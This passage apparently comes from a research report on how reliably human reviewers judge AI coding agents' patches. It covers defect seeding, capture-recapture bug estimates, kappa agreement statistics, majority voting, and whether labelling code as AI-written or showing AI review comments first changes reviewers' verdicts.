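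The assumption most likely to fail is that the reviewers' findings are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a bug the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. In practice, some bugs are easier than others for every reviewer to find. The bugs both reviewers find are then mostly easy ones, so the reviewers look more thorough than they are and the estimated total is too low.

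The detection rates from the experiments show how far off this estimate can be. If code had 100 flaws as easy to find as the SQL injection, which 65% of reviewers found, and 100 as hard as the negative holidays, which 21% found, two reviewers working independently would each find about 86 flaws. On average, both would find 42.3 of the easy flaws and 4.4 of the hard ones, an overlap of 46.7. Multiplying 86 by 86 and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 160 flaws, when there are 200.

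If the code had 100 more flaws like the logged password, which 3% of reviewers found, each reviewer would find three more, and the overlap between their findings would hardly change. The estimate would rise from about 160 to about 170, while the true number would rise from 200 to 300. If neither reviewer opened the error-handling code, the bugs in it would not affect the estimate at all.

More reviewers of the same kind would not solve this, because they would share the blind spot. Choosing reviewers who look for different things, such as a maintainer and a security engineer, helps more. But if their interests hardly overlap, the estimate will be too high instead of too low. Suppose one reviewer reads for security and finds 12 bugs, the other reads for speed and finds 10, and only 2 bugs are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 60 bugs, which may be far too many.

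The reviewers must not see each other's comments, which on GitHub means giving them separate copies of the pull request. Otherwise the second reviewer will confirm what the first one found, which inflates the overlap. Somebody also has to check that the reported bugs are real. If two of the first reviewer's 12 bugs were false alarms, the estimate would be 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17, instead of 20.

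Seeding defects uses a version of the same calculation, with the researcher in place of the first reviewer. If a researcher plants ten bugs and a reviewer finds six of them, the reviewer's detection rate is 60%. If the reviewer also finds nine bugs that nobody planted, the estimated total of unplanted bugs is about 15 (9 ÷ 0.6). This requires only one reviewer, but the estimate is accurate only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the natural ones. Planted bugs are often easier to find, since a person had to think of them.

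The estimate is best treated as a minimum when judging a panel. If two maintainers independently read 50 patches that the panel accepted, and the overlap in the bugs they find implies that several others remain unseen, the true number is probably higher. An estimate of zero is only weak evidence that no bugs remain.

### Seeding defects in AI-written code

None of the experiments above used code from a coding agent, and the records from Chromium and Chromium OS end before such agents existed. Applying their detection rates to agents' patches is therefore a guess. Agents may make fewer textbook mistakes, such as using MD5, which would leave the less familiar flaws that reviewers tend to miss. If agents also produce changes that spread across many directories, the Chromium OS results suggest that reviewers will do even worse. Tidy, well-commented code could make review easier or make reviewers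 less careful.

To measure directly what reviewers miss, researchers would give them agent-written patches with known flaws and count how many they accept. Counting the vulnerabilities in agents' merged code isn't a substitute, because it leaves out the flawed patches that reviewers rejected and because, as an earlier section showed, many merges have no record that a person read the code.

Agents' own failures are a good source of seeds. For example, Wang and colleagues found faulty patches among those that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Each is a real mistake in an agent's own style, with a test that proves it is wrong, and a researcher could add these patches to a panel's workload unedited. The researcher would still have to plant some vulnerabilities by hand, because ordinary tests don't catch flaws like the logged password.

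METR's study unintentionally provides a rough test of how often reviewers miss bugs, because it included 31 patches that had failed the automated grader. The maintainers considered almost none of them valid, which suggests that they seldom accept code whose faults an ordinary test exposes. But an automated grader already rejects those patches. The false acceptances that matter for a benchmark are among the patches that pass the grader, where any remaining faults are ones its tests didn't catch.

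The mix of seeded faults needs as much thought as their number. Suppose the panel accepts 10% of patches with obvious faults and 80% of patches with subtle ones. If 70% of the bad patches in the real workload have obvious faults and the rest have subtle ones, the false acceptance rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%. A researcher who seeded only obvious faults would report 10%. The real mix is rarely known, so it is safer to report the acceptance rate for each type of fault and show how the corrected score changes with the mix.

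The flawed patches should look like the other patches and make up a modest share of the work, or the reviewers will start looking for them. They should also stay in private copies of the repository, as METR's patches did, so that a missed vulnerability never reaches users.

A small panel could realistically review fifty seeded patches. If the reviewers accept five of them, the false acceptance rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. In the last section's example, with a raw acceptance rate of 34% and a golden baseline of 68%, the corrected share of good patches would be between about 28% and 47%. That range is still wide, but unlike the earlier 41%, it would be based on a measurement of the reviewers.

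## Measuring how far reviewers agree

A panel study measures error rates only for the reviewers who took part. If two maintainers of the same project would give opposite verdicts on a patch, an agent's score depends partly on which of them the researcher recruited. Neither METR's panel, which had one reviewer per patch, nor Cognition's launch post for FrontierCode shows how often maintainers disagree. To find out, a researcher has to compare the verdicts of two people who reviewed the same patches independently.

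### Agreement and chance

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 patches:

| | Second accepts | Second refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| First refuses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 76 of the 100 patches (68 accepted by both and 8 refused by both). If each had accepted 80 patches at random, they would both have accepted about 64 (80% of 80) and both refused about 4 (20% of 20). They would therefore have agreed on about 68 patches by chance, only about eight fewer than they did after reading the code.

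Kappa expresses this gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68)
      = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25
```

Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. A kappa of 0.61 or higher is commonly called "substantial" agreement.

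The 76% agreement rate is misleadingly high because most of it comes from patches that both reviewers accepted. They agreed much less on rejections, with the second reviewer rejecting only 8 of the 20 patches that the first rejected.

Kappa also depends on the share of patches that are good, even when the reviewers' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of good patches and refuse 90% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of patches whatever the share of good ones. If half of the patches are good, their kappa is 0.64. If 95% are good, each reviewer accepts 86% of all patches, so chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25.

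The lower kappa is informative, although people often treat it as a defect of the statistic. In the second set, each reviewer refuses 14 of every 100 patches, and between nine and ten of those are good, so a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Kappa describes how well the verdicts separate this particular set of patches, so comparing kappas from panels with very different acceptance rates makes little sense. Publishing the four counts in the table lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

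Real data show the same effect. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether coding agents follow a project's rules. Two raters audited 150 of the benchmark's checks. They agreed 99.3% of the time on one question, with a kappa of 0.89. On another, they agreed less often (96.7%), but kappa was higher (0.93). From these figures, chance agreement works out to about 94% on the first question and about 50% on the second.

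Kappa is also unstable in small samples. Two people classifying research papers for *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) agreed for 27 of 30 papers on whether one rare category applied, with a kappa of 0.53. After they amended their definitions, they agreed on 28, and kappa rose to 0.79. Part of that rise came from the extra agreement, and part came from the category becoming more common, from 12% of their answers to 20%, which lowers chance agreement. In the invented example with 100 patches, a 95% interval for the kappa of 0.25 runs from about 0 to 0.5, and halving its width would take 400 patches.

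*Methodological Harness* uses raw agreement instead of kappa when one answer is extremely common. This avoids a misleadingly low kappa, but it makes reviewers look more consistent than they are because raw agreement includes matches expected by chance, so it is better to report both.

### Opposing votes in OpenStack and Qt

*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence on merge verdicts. It covers two projects from OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, and two from Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Both communities use Gerrit, with votes from −2 to +2. The researchers counted a patch as divided if any single revision received both a positive and a negative score.

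| Project | Patches with several reviewers | Divided | Share divided | Mean reviewers on undivided patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova (OpenStack) | 21,224 | 6,703 | 32% | 3.7 |
| Neutron (OpenStack) | 9,936 | 3,696 | 37% | 4.1 |
| QtBase | 12,459 | 2,329 | 19% | 2.3 |
| Qt Creator | 6,075 | 905 | 15% | 2.2 |

The range of 15% to 37% covers only the 49,694 patches in the four projects that had more than one reviewer. Most patches in the Qt projects had a single reviewer, so no disagreement was possible. When those patches are included, reviewers disagreed on about 6% of all patches in QtBase and 2% in Qt Creator.

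Patches with more votes have more chances of receiving an opposing one, so the higher rates in OpenStack don't show that its reviewers were more inclined to disagree. If every reviewer independently approved 80% of patches, two reviewers would split on 32% of them and four would split on 59%.

These rates can't be converted to a kappa either, because kappa also depends on how the reviewers' agreements divide between approvals and objections. If two reviewers disagreed on 15% of patches and both approved the other 85%, kappa would be slightly below zero. If they instead both approved half of that 85% and both objected to the other half, it would be 0.7.

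The votes were also not independent, because reviewers could see the scores already given. Hirao and colleagues mention "lazy consensus", in which a reviewer stays out of a discussion once someone else has raised a concern. A patch that gets an early objection may go back to its author without anyone voting the other way, leaving no disagreement on record. Active reviewers may also feel pressure to criticise a patch heading towards a merge.

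The order of the votes fits this account. According to the paper's summary, approval came before objection in 70% of divided patches. That figure seems to be an average over the five most active reviewers in each project, and the paper's counts for all divided patches give about 80%. In the two Qt projects, the share was 78%. If a divided patch had exactly two reviewers and they voted in random order, the approval would come first half the time, and Qt's patches had only slightly more than two reviewers on average. Reviewers' ability to see earlier votes is a likely reason for the difference, though approving a patch may also take less time than finding a fault.

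When the opposing scores were equally strong (+1 against −1, or +2 against −2), the project eventually merged the patch in 71% of cases. The number of reviewers on each side could still differ, with three approvals against one objection, for example. The 71% doesn't show that the approvers were usually right, because the author may have fixed the problem before the merge. The order of the scores seems to matter, since Nova merged 46% of patches where a +2 came before a −2, but 94% where the −2 came first.

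### Agreement on evidence and maintainability

Researchers have measured independent agreement more carefully on narrower questions than whether to merge. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) had two raters label 25 pull requests, 13 by agents and 12 by humans, without telling them which were which. The raters judged whether each pull request contained evidence that somebody had checked the work, at four levels: the original requirement, the behaviour of the whole system, the connections between its parts, and the logic inside a module. At each level, they recorded evidence of both the work and a check, only the work, or only a check, or marked the level as not applicable.

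Over the 100 labels from each rater, kappa was 0.154 overall and no higher than 0.184 at any level, below the minimum of 0.61 that Dautovi and Wu had set in advance.

Because the raters agreed so weakly, the researchers could not validate the tool they had built for the same task, which relies partly on a language model. The tool matched the final human labels between 4% and 60% of the time, depending on the level, but nobody can say how much of the mismatch came from the tool's errors. The comparison between agents and humans also depended on who did the labelling. One rater found complete evidence more often in agents' pull requests, by 2 percentage points, while the other found it more often in humans', by 10 points. After the raters and Dautovi settled the disagreements together, humans led by 19 points, a larger lead than either rater had originally found.

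These ratings don't show that maintainers agree this badly about merging, because the four levels come from an engineering framework that few open-source projects follow, and "would you merge this?" is a far more familiar question. Agreement this low is not unique to VeeReview, though. For *Source Code Properties of Defective Infrastructure as Code Scripts* (2018), raters sorted 1,021 code changes from one organisation by type of defect and agreed on 509 of them, with a kappa of 0.21.

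Maintainability is closer to what reviewers decide, since Beller and colleagues found that it accounts for most of the changes made during review. The best-known expert ratings of it come from Schnappinger and colleagues, who collected about 2,000 assessments from 70 professionals in 2020. At least three experts rated each Java file on a four-point scale, and they disagreed substantially on 17% of the files, according to *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024). On its page at the Technical University of Munich, the research group says that disagreement was frequent and recommends relying on the consensus of several experts.

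Borg and colleagues also report that the average expert had an F1 score of 0.88 against the consensus. F1 combines two shares: how many of the files an expert called maintainable were maintainable according to the consensus, and how many of the maintainable files the expert recognised. Somebody who called every file maintainable without reading any would also score 0.88, because 78% of the files were maintainable, giving 78% on the first share and 100% on the second.

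The average expert scored 0.83 on AUC, which measures how reliably ratings place maintainable files above unmaintainable ones. Guessing scores 0.5. The experts' score is probably too high, because each expert's own rating presumably helped form the consensus it was compared with. The experts also rated whole files, while a maintainer who sees only a diff has less information.

### Why reviewers disagree

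A single agreement figure mixes several causes, and they call for different remedies.

Reviewers may apply different criteria. One maintainer rejects the sixty-line patch from the averaging example because it duplicates a helper, while another thinks the duplication is harmless. *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023) found that most disagreements between its raters were of this kind. One rater would label a discussion as about the design of a solution and the other would label it as about the solution's intended use, and neither was necessarily wrong.

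A rubric can remove much of this disagreement. In *Methodological Harness*, agreement on one category rose from 77% to 90% after the coders revised their definitions. The raters for *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* were almost unanimous about whether a check encoded a project's rule, because they could read the exact sentence that stated the rule. They disagreed more about whether a check applied in the right situations, which took more judgment.

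However, a rubric produces agreement by choosing one criterion, and two reviewers who apply the same bad rule will agree perfectly. If a project's maintainers really do differ about duplication, a panel that reports 50% acceptance describes the project better than a rubric that makes everyone reject the code. Discussion may not settle such differences. In one case from QtBase, one reviewer gave a patch +2 and another gave it −2 because they thought it should have covered more. The two argued for five days without agreeing. The patch's author abandoned it a month later and never submitted another to the project.

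Reviewers often give different verdicts because one of them has missed something. Hirao and colleagues read 630 patches that had received both +1 and −1 but no stronger score, and found no real disagreement in 407 of them, about two thirds. Most often, the objector had noticed a problem that the approver hadn't. Discussion resolves this quickly, since an approver who sees the problem will usually change their verdict, but a rubric helps only if its author anticipated the problem.

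Reviewers also know different things about the project. A Qt reviewer objected to a patch, suspecting that other parts of the code needed the same fix, and withdrew the objection when a colleague explained that they didn't. In *A Full-fledged Commit Message Quality Checker Based on Machine Learning* (2023), experts labelling developers' descriptions of their changes disagreed partly because the descriptions left out context. A panel can reduce these differences in knowledge by giving every reviewer the full issue discussion and the project's guidelines. Some of the remaining differences will come out when the reviewers talk to each other.

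The remaining causes have nothing to do with the code. The researchers could classify why Nova's developers abandoned 104 patches that had received both +2 and −2. In 56 of them, the main concern lay outside the patch. For example, another patch had already fixed the problem, or the release schedule had no room for the change. Of the Nova patches that were merged despite such a split, 61% were merged without a revision to address the objection, mostly because the obstacle was timing. This was rare in QtBase.

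Reviewers who agree about the code may still disagree about whether the project wants the change now, so neither a code-quality rubric nor a discussion of the code will remove these splits. A panel can avoid them by asking reviewers to assume that the project wants the change. A researcher who uses the merge record has to sort the reasons afterwards, which people can do consistently. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, coders read 717 pull requests and sorted the refusals into failures by the agent, reasons unrelated to its work, and unknown, with a kappa of about 0.90. That figure measures agreement on how to classify a recorded reason, a much easier task than deciding whether to merge.

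### Discussing without losing the independent verdicts

Discussion can also spread an error from one rater to another. Dautovi and Wu told their raters to ignore whether a project had merged the pull request. But on the question about requirements, one rater found complete evidence in 20 of the 21 merged pull requests and in only one of the four that weren't merged. The other rater's labels showed a much weaker pattern. The labels they agreed on after discussion matched the first rater's pattern exactly, so the consensus may largely reflect that rater's reliance on whether the pull request was merged.

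A panel should record each reviewer's verdict before discussion starts and keep that record afterwards. If agreement rises from 76% to 95% once the reviewers have read each other's comments, most of the disagreement probably came from missed facts or missing background. If agreement hardly changes, the reviewers probably differ over criteria, and the researcher should say so. Only the figure from before the discussion measures independent agreement, because people also give way to confident colleagues.

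Reviewers with the same criteria and knowledge will still disagree sometimes, because one person can judge a borderline patch differently on different days. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by showing reviewers some of the same patches again several weeks later. Suppose two reviewers disagree on 24% of patches, and each reverses their own verdict on 12% of the repeats. Two equally inconsistent reviewers with identical standards would disagree on about 12% of patches, so about half of the original disagreement comes from inconsistency and the rest from lasting differences between the reviewers. If reviewers remember their earlier verdicts, this method will underestimate their inconsistency.

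### The ceiling on a grader's score

Noise in the reviewers' verdicts limits how well any automated grader can appear to do. Suppose each patch has one right answer, and every reviewer independently gets 15% of patches wrong:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect grader matches one reviewer | 0.85 | 85% |
| One reviewer matches another | 0.85² + 0.15² | 74.5% |
| A majority of three reviewers is right | 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 | about 94% |

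Two reviewers agree when both are right (72.25%) or both are wrong (2.25%). They agree with each other less often than either agrees with the perfect grader, because both can make mistakes.

A grader can therefore agree with a reviewer more often than two reviewers agree with each other, up to 85% of the time in this case. A grader that is right on 90% of patches, and whose errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, will match one reviewer 78% of the time. That is only slightly more often than a second reviewer would, although the grader makes a third fewer mistakes than that reviewer.

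A grader that matches a reviewer on more than 85% of patches must be repeating some of that reviewer's mistakes. This is a risk when a developer trains a model on one person's verdicts. If the reference standard is instead the majority verdict of three reviewers, a grader can match it on up to about 94% of patches without repeating its mistakes.

For the same reason, a program can match a consensus better than an individual expert does without being better than the experts as a group. Borg and colleagues report that a tool from CodeScene, the company where two of them work, predicted the consensus on maintainability better than the average expert did. This result is useful, but it can't show that the tool is better than the consensus, because the tool was scored against the consensus.

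Reviewers' error rates can also be estimated from their agreement. If errors are independent and equally common on good and bad patches, the 76% agreement in the opening example implies that each reviewer is wrong about 14% of the time. For reviewers with that error rate to accept 80% of the patches, about 92 of the 100 must be good. Each reviewer's 20 refusals would then include about 13 good patches. Two reviewers can therefore each be right on 86% of patches while most of their refusals are mistakes, which is why their kappa is only 0.25. The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful, given how many planted vulnerabilities reviewers overlook, so this calculation can help check whether a set of figures is plausible, but it can't replace golden patches and seeded defects.

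### When a majority is wrong

The 94% holds only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose 10% of patches fool every reviewer, perhaps because nobody opens the error-handling code, and each reviewer makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to bring their total error rate to 15%. Any two reviewers now agree on about 91% of patches, up from 74.5%, but a majority of three is right on only 89%, down from 94%. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

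Majority voting does even worse on faults that most reviewers miss. In the experiment with negative holidays, 21% of people found the flaw in their first review. If three people review the code independently at that rate, the chance that at least two of them find the flaw is only 11%, so a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer. The chance that at least one finds it is 51%.

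One confirmed bug should therefore outweigh any number of approvals, but this rule should not extend to every objection. If three reviewers each independently reject 20% of good patches, a panel that rejects a patch whenever any of them objects will reject 49% of good patches.

When reviewers disagree about criteria, a vote shows which preference is more common on the panel. If two of three reviewers dislike duplicated code, the majority will refuse the sixty-line patch, and a different three might reverse the result. Adding reviewers brings the result closer to the average view of people who accept such invitations, which may differ from that of whoever has authority over that part of the code. Projects don't decide by majority vote either. In OpenStack and Qt, a single −2 blocks a patch until somebody resolves it.

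Voting also does little for borderline patches. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of accepting a patch, so does a majority of three. Dautovi and Wu found something similar when they took the majority of three runs to stabilise their AI judge. The share of verdicts that changed between identical attempts fell only from 21.1% to 17.6%, a drop they couldn't distinguish from chance. This may be because the instability was concentrated in a few cases where the model was nearly undecided.

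A panel that decides by a majority of three doesn't need three reviews of every patch, because the third reviewer can't change the outcome when the first two agree. If each reviewer independently errs on 15% of patches, the first two will disagree on 25.5% of them. Calling in the third reviewer only for those patches takes an average of about 2.3 reviews per patch and gives the same verdicts.

The researcher should keep the individual votes. If a grader fails a patch that all three reviewers accepted, it is probably wrong, but if only two of the three accepted the patch, the grader may be right. The researchers who labelled commit messages dropped every message on which their experts disagreed. This gives cleaner labels, but a grader tested only on the remaining cases will score better than it would on the full range of patches a project receives. Reporting scores separately for unanimous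 and divided patches keeps the disputed cases in the test without mixing them with the cleaner labels.

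## Deciding whether reviewers should know that an AI wrote the code

Reviewers can agree and still share a bias. If knowing that an AI wrote a patch makes every member of a panel a little harsher, neither a second reviewer nor a majority vote will reveal the bias. METR didn't tell its maintainers which patches came from agents, a precaution called blinding. Reviewers at work often do know, because the agent submits from its own account or adds a line to the commit identifying itself. A researcher must choose between hiding the code's origin and letting reviewers see what they would see in a real project.

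### Two opposite errors and their effect on a score

Knowing that an AI wrote the code could cause automation bias, in which a reviewer accepts the code with less checking than it needs. It could also cause undue distrust, in which a reviewer rejects code they would accept from a colleague. Or it could help, if the reviewer checks more carefully and catches real faults.

The table applies each possibility to the first section's 100 invented patches, 60 of which are good, as if an agent had written them all. The effect sizes are also invented.

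| Effect of the label | Good patches accepted (of 60) | Bad patches accepted (of 40) | Acceptance rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 48 | 10 | 58% | 22 |
| Automation bias | 54 | 18 | 72% | 24 |
| Undue distrust | 42 | 10 | 52% | 28 |
| Closer checking | 48 | 4 | 52% | 16 |

If reviewers accept less code after learning that an AI wrote it, that doesn't show they are unfair to AI, because they may be checking more closely. Undue distrust and closer checking both lower the acceptance rate to 52%, but distrust raises the number of wrong verdicts from 22 to 28, while closer checking cuts it to 16. To tell which has happened, a researcher needs patches whose quality is already known.

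Correcting for the panel's errors won't help if the error rates come from code without the AI label. Golden patches are human-written, so they can't truthfully be labelled as AI-written. Suppose the researcher measures the rates on unlabelled code (reviewers accept 80% of good patches and 25% of bad ones) and applies them to labelled patches, of which 60% are good. The corrected share of good patches is (72 − 25) / 55 = 85% with automation bias and (52 − 25) / 55 = 49% with undue distrust. Closer checking also gives 49%, so the correction underestimates the agent's share of good patches because reviewers checked them more carefully.

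### Refusals, competence ratings and eye movements

The earliest experiments on authorship labels predate today's language models. In 2020, Huang, Leach and colleagues recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed pull requests labeled as the work of a man, a woman or an automated repair program. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students accepted slightly fewer of the pull requests with the machine label. According to *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024), the students also admitted to a bias against machine-written code. They justified it by calling such code too complex and hard to understand, although people had written the code with that label.

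Bertram, Hong and colleagues tracked reviewers' eye movements in the same year. According to *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026), reviewers who believed that a patch was automated shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. That could be sensible if the agent wrote the tests, since such tests may check very little. But when a panel reviews patches that have already passed a benchmark's tests, its job is to find what those tests missed, and reviewers are more likely to find that in the code.

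Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) studied ratings of the code's author instead. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who didn't use AI tools themselves. They marked the engineers down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for reviewers who did use AI.

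Only 41% of the reviewers used AI, so the penalty might largely disappear as more people adopt it. But it might persist if people who already liked AI adopted it first and later adopters stay sceptical. Schilke and Reimann (2025) expect it to last. In 13 experiments on tasks from data analysis to creative writing, they found that people trusted others less for disclosing AI use, even if the AI had only proofread the work. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who liked technology.

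A reviewer who thinks less of a colleague for using AI may still judge the code correctly. They may approve the pull request anyway, or catch a bug they would otherwise have missed.

### More time on labelled code

Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. The researchers took the code from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects to make sure that people had written all of it. They planted faults in the code and marked some passages as the output of CodeForgeAI, a made-up tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the mark and others saw it without, so the code itself couldn't explain a difference in how they read it.

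Participants spent longer looking at marked code, except on very short passages, where the mark made no meaningful difference. On a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, the mark added roughly five seconds, or 33%. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added 15 seconds, or 60%.

The researchers measured thoroughness by how far the eye jumps between the points where it rests. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones skimming. The mark didn't change this distance, so they concluded that reviewers spent more time on the code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

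This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. If a reviewer reads a difficult passage line by line twice, their eyes make jumps of the same length both times, yet most people would call the second reading more thorough. Khojah and colleagues also cite earlier work that linked longer gazes at buggy code to finding more bugs.

Besides identifying the code as AI-written, the mark highlighted the passage and quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth to check that the code did what the prompt asked. Some of the extra time may therefore come from having a description to check against, rather than from knowing that an AI wrote the code. An experiment could separate these effects by showing the same description with the unmarked code, as an ordinary comment.

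In interviews, 20 participants said they had judged code labelled as AI-written the same way as unlabelled code, and 12 said they had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. A label could therefore change why reviewers on a panel reject code, even if the number of rejections stayed the same.

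### No detectable AI penalty at Microsoft, but a junior one

In a much larger experiment, Butler and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025 (1,788 reviews in total). Each commit message included a sentence on whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The page also listed the author as either a junior (Level 1) engineer or a principal engineer. The researchers randomly assigned these combinations of AI use and seniority to the pieces of code.

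The AI sentence had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. On the researchers' combined scale for the author's competence, the estimated effect was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.06. The penalty that Gai and colleagues found would be about −0.28 on the same scale.

Almost all participants (97.8%) used AI to generate code at least occasionally, which fits Gai and colleagues' finding that AI users showed no penalty. But the sentence described AI as a tool used by a named engineer, so the result may not apply to a pull request from an agent that worked largely alone, where no human author vouches for the code.

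Some participants may also have missed the sentence, since the researchers didn't check whether each person had noticed it. At least some did see it, because in the optional written feedback, reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses on code with the AI sentence and in 7 of 236 on code without it. If only half of the participants noticed it, the effect on those who did would be about twice the measured one, and the lower end of the interval would be around −0.26, close to the penalty in China.

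Reviewers did rate the same code lower for quality, readability and security when it seemed to come from a junior engineer, and they also considered the author less competent. Junior authors scored 0.18 lower than principal authors on the competence scale, and their code scored 0.15 lower on the code scale. There was no detectable difference in bias between senior and junior reviewers.

Rank had no detectable effect on the number of comments, so the bias may affect reviewers' opinions more than their actions. In an earlier study of over two million reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of receiving strong pushback than junior ones. Butler and colleagues estimate that bias against identical code could explain about a third of that difference, but they warn that the estimate is rough because it compares ratings in an experiment with behaviour in real reviews. Yabesi and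 colleagues had found no effect of seniority on judgments of code quality, but their participants were students, who have less experience working in a hierarchy.

Panel reviewers should not see the submitter's name, photo or job title, or whether an AI wrote the code. If they see golden patches under the names of well-known contributors, they may accept more of them, which would raise the golden baseline and lower the agents' corrected scores. The same bias could explain some of the link in the AIDev data between a submitter's standing and whether their code is merged.

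### Does an AI label make reviewers miss bugs?

The experiments by Khojah and colleagues and by Butler and colleagues used code with known faults, but neither group reported how many faults reviewers found. Khojah's group told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The experiments therefore can't distinguish closer checking from undue distrust, or show whether reviewers who gave similar ratings with and without the label caught the same bugs.

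Somebody could still count the bugs in the Microsoft data, since reviewers attached their comments to particular lines. The count would be imperfect because comments were optional for 55% of the reviews, and some participants left none even on faulty code.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' decisions with the right answer in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 participants to review a change and to accept or reject a proposed revision of it, a small edit that a reviewer on GitHub can apply with one click. A label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, the code was simple or complex, and the revision was correct or incorrect.

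Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

This is the most direct test of automation bias among the label experiments, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. Each participant saw only one of the two labels, so if about half of the 385 participants received an incorrect revision, fewer than 100 of them saw each label. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only a difference in false acceptance of at least around 20 percentage points. Accepting a small edit is also an easier decision than approving a whole pull request.

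In a 2024 laboratory study, Tang and colleagues asked 28 participants to check and repair code written by a language model. Rahman and colleagues report that participants who knew a model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. Repairing code differs from reviewing it, but the extra effort resembles the closer checking in the opening table.

There is very little evidence that an AI label makes reviewers miss more bugs. Reviewers may still check AI-written code too little because it looks polished or passes its tests. Hiding the author wouldn't prevent this, since the code would look just as polished and pass the same tests without a label.

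### Reviewers who see an AI's comments first

AI reviewers now comment on many pull requests before a person reads them. These comments could influence the person's review, whether a human or an AI wrote the code. The experimental evidence on this influence is more direct than the evidence on labeling code as AI-written.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, report an experiment with 29 developers and small programs in Java and Python. The researchers planted 48 issues in the programs, ranging from duplicated code to errors of logic. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 under each of these conditions:

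- The developer worked alone.
- The developer started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4.
- The developer started from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers presented it as AI-generated, but they had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it.

Developers reported a median of 50% of the planted issues whether they worked alone or started from ChatGPT's review, even though that review already covered 42% of the issues on average. Those who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total (11.8 per review, compared with 7.7), but many of the extra ones were minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers gave ChatGPT's additional issues an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones.

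These figures suggest that the developers searched less on their own. If they had still found half of the issues, independently of ChatGPT, the two together would have missed only 0.58 × 0.50 = 29% and reported 71%. The realistic figure is probably lower, since people and AI systems often find the same easy issues. But the developers should have reached 50% even if ChatGPT had found nothing that they would have missed, so its help appears to have gained them almost nothing.

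The locations of their comments support this. Developers who had ChatGPT's review commented mostly on lines it had already flagged, and together they covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working without the review.

In the study's statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost exactly the same with and without ChatGPT's review. But with only 24 reviews in each condition, the standard error is large enough that the odds with ChatGPT's review could be anywhere from about half to about double the odds without it.

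Developers who received the complete review kept nearly all of it and so reported nearly every planted issue. They didn't finish faster than those who worked alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) likewise point out in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* that reviewers still have to inspect the code themselves as well as check the AI's comments.

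Today's AI reviewers should find more problems than GPT-4 did, and human reviewers who follow them will probably find more too. But those human reviewers will also tend to miss whatever the AI misses, which makes their verdict less useful as an independent check.

People may follow AI comments less readily in real projects. The developers in the experiment kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from humans. The two figures measure different things, since keeping a comment in a review takes no effort, while adopting a suggestion means changing the code. Even a maintainer who ignores an AI's suggestion may have spent the review looking at the lines it flagged.

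Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments. A panel can easily do this and record the verdict before and after, as it would with a discussion between reviewers.

### What reviewers say and what they do

When researchers ask developers directly, most report that they are stricter with AI. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They asked the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests:

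| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review over unclear ownership | 14.6% | 29.3% |

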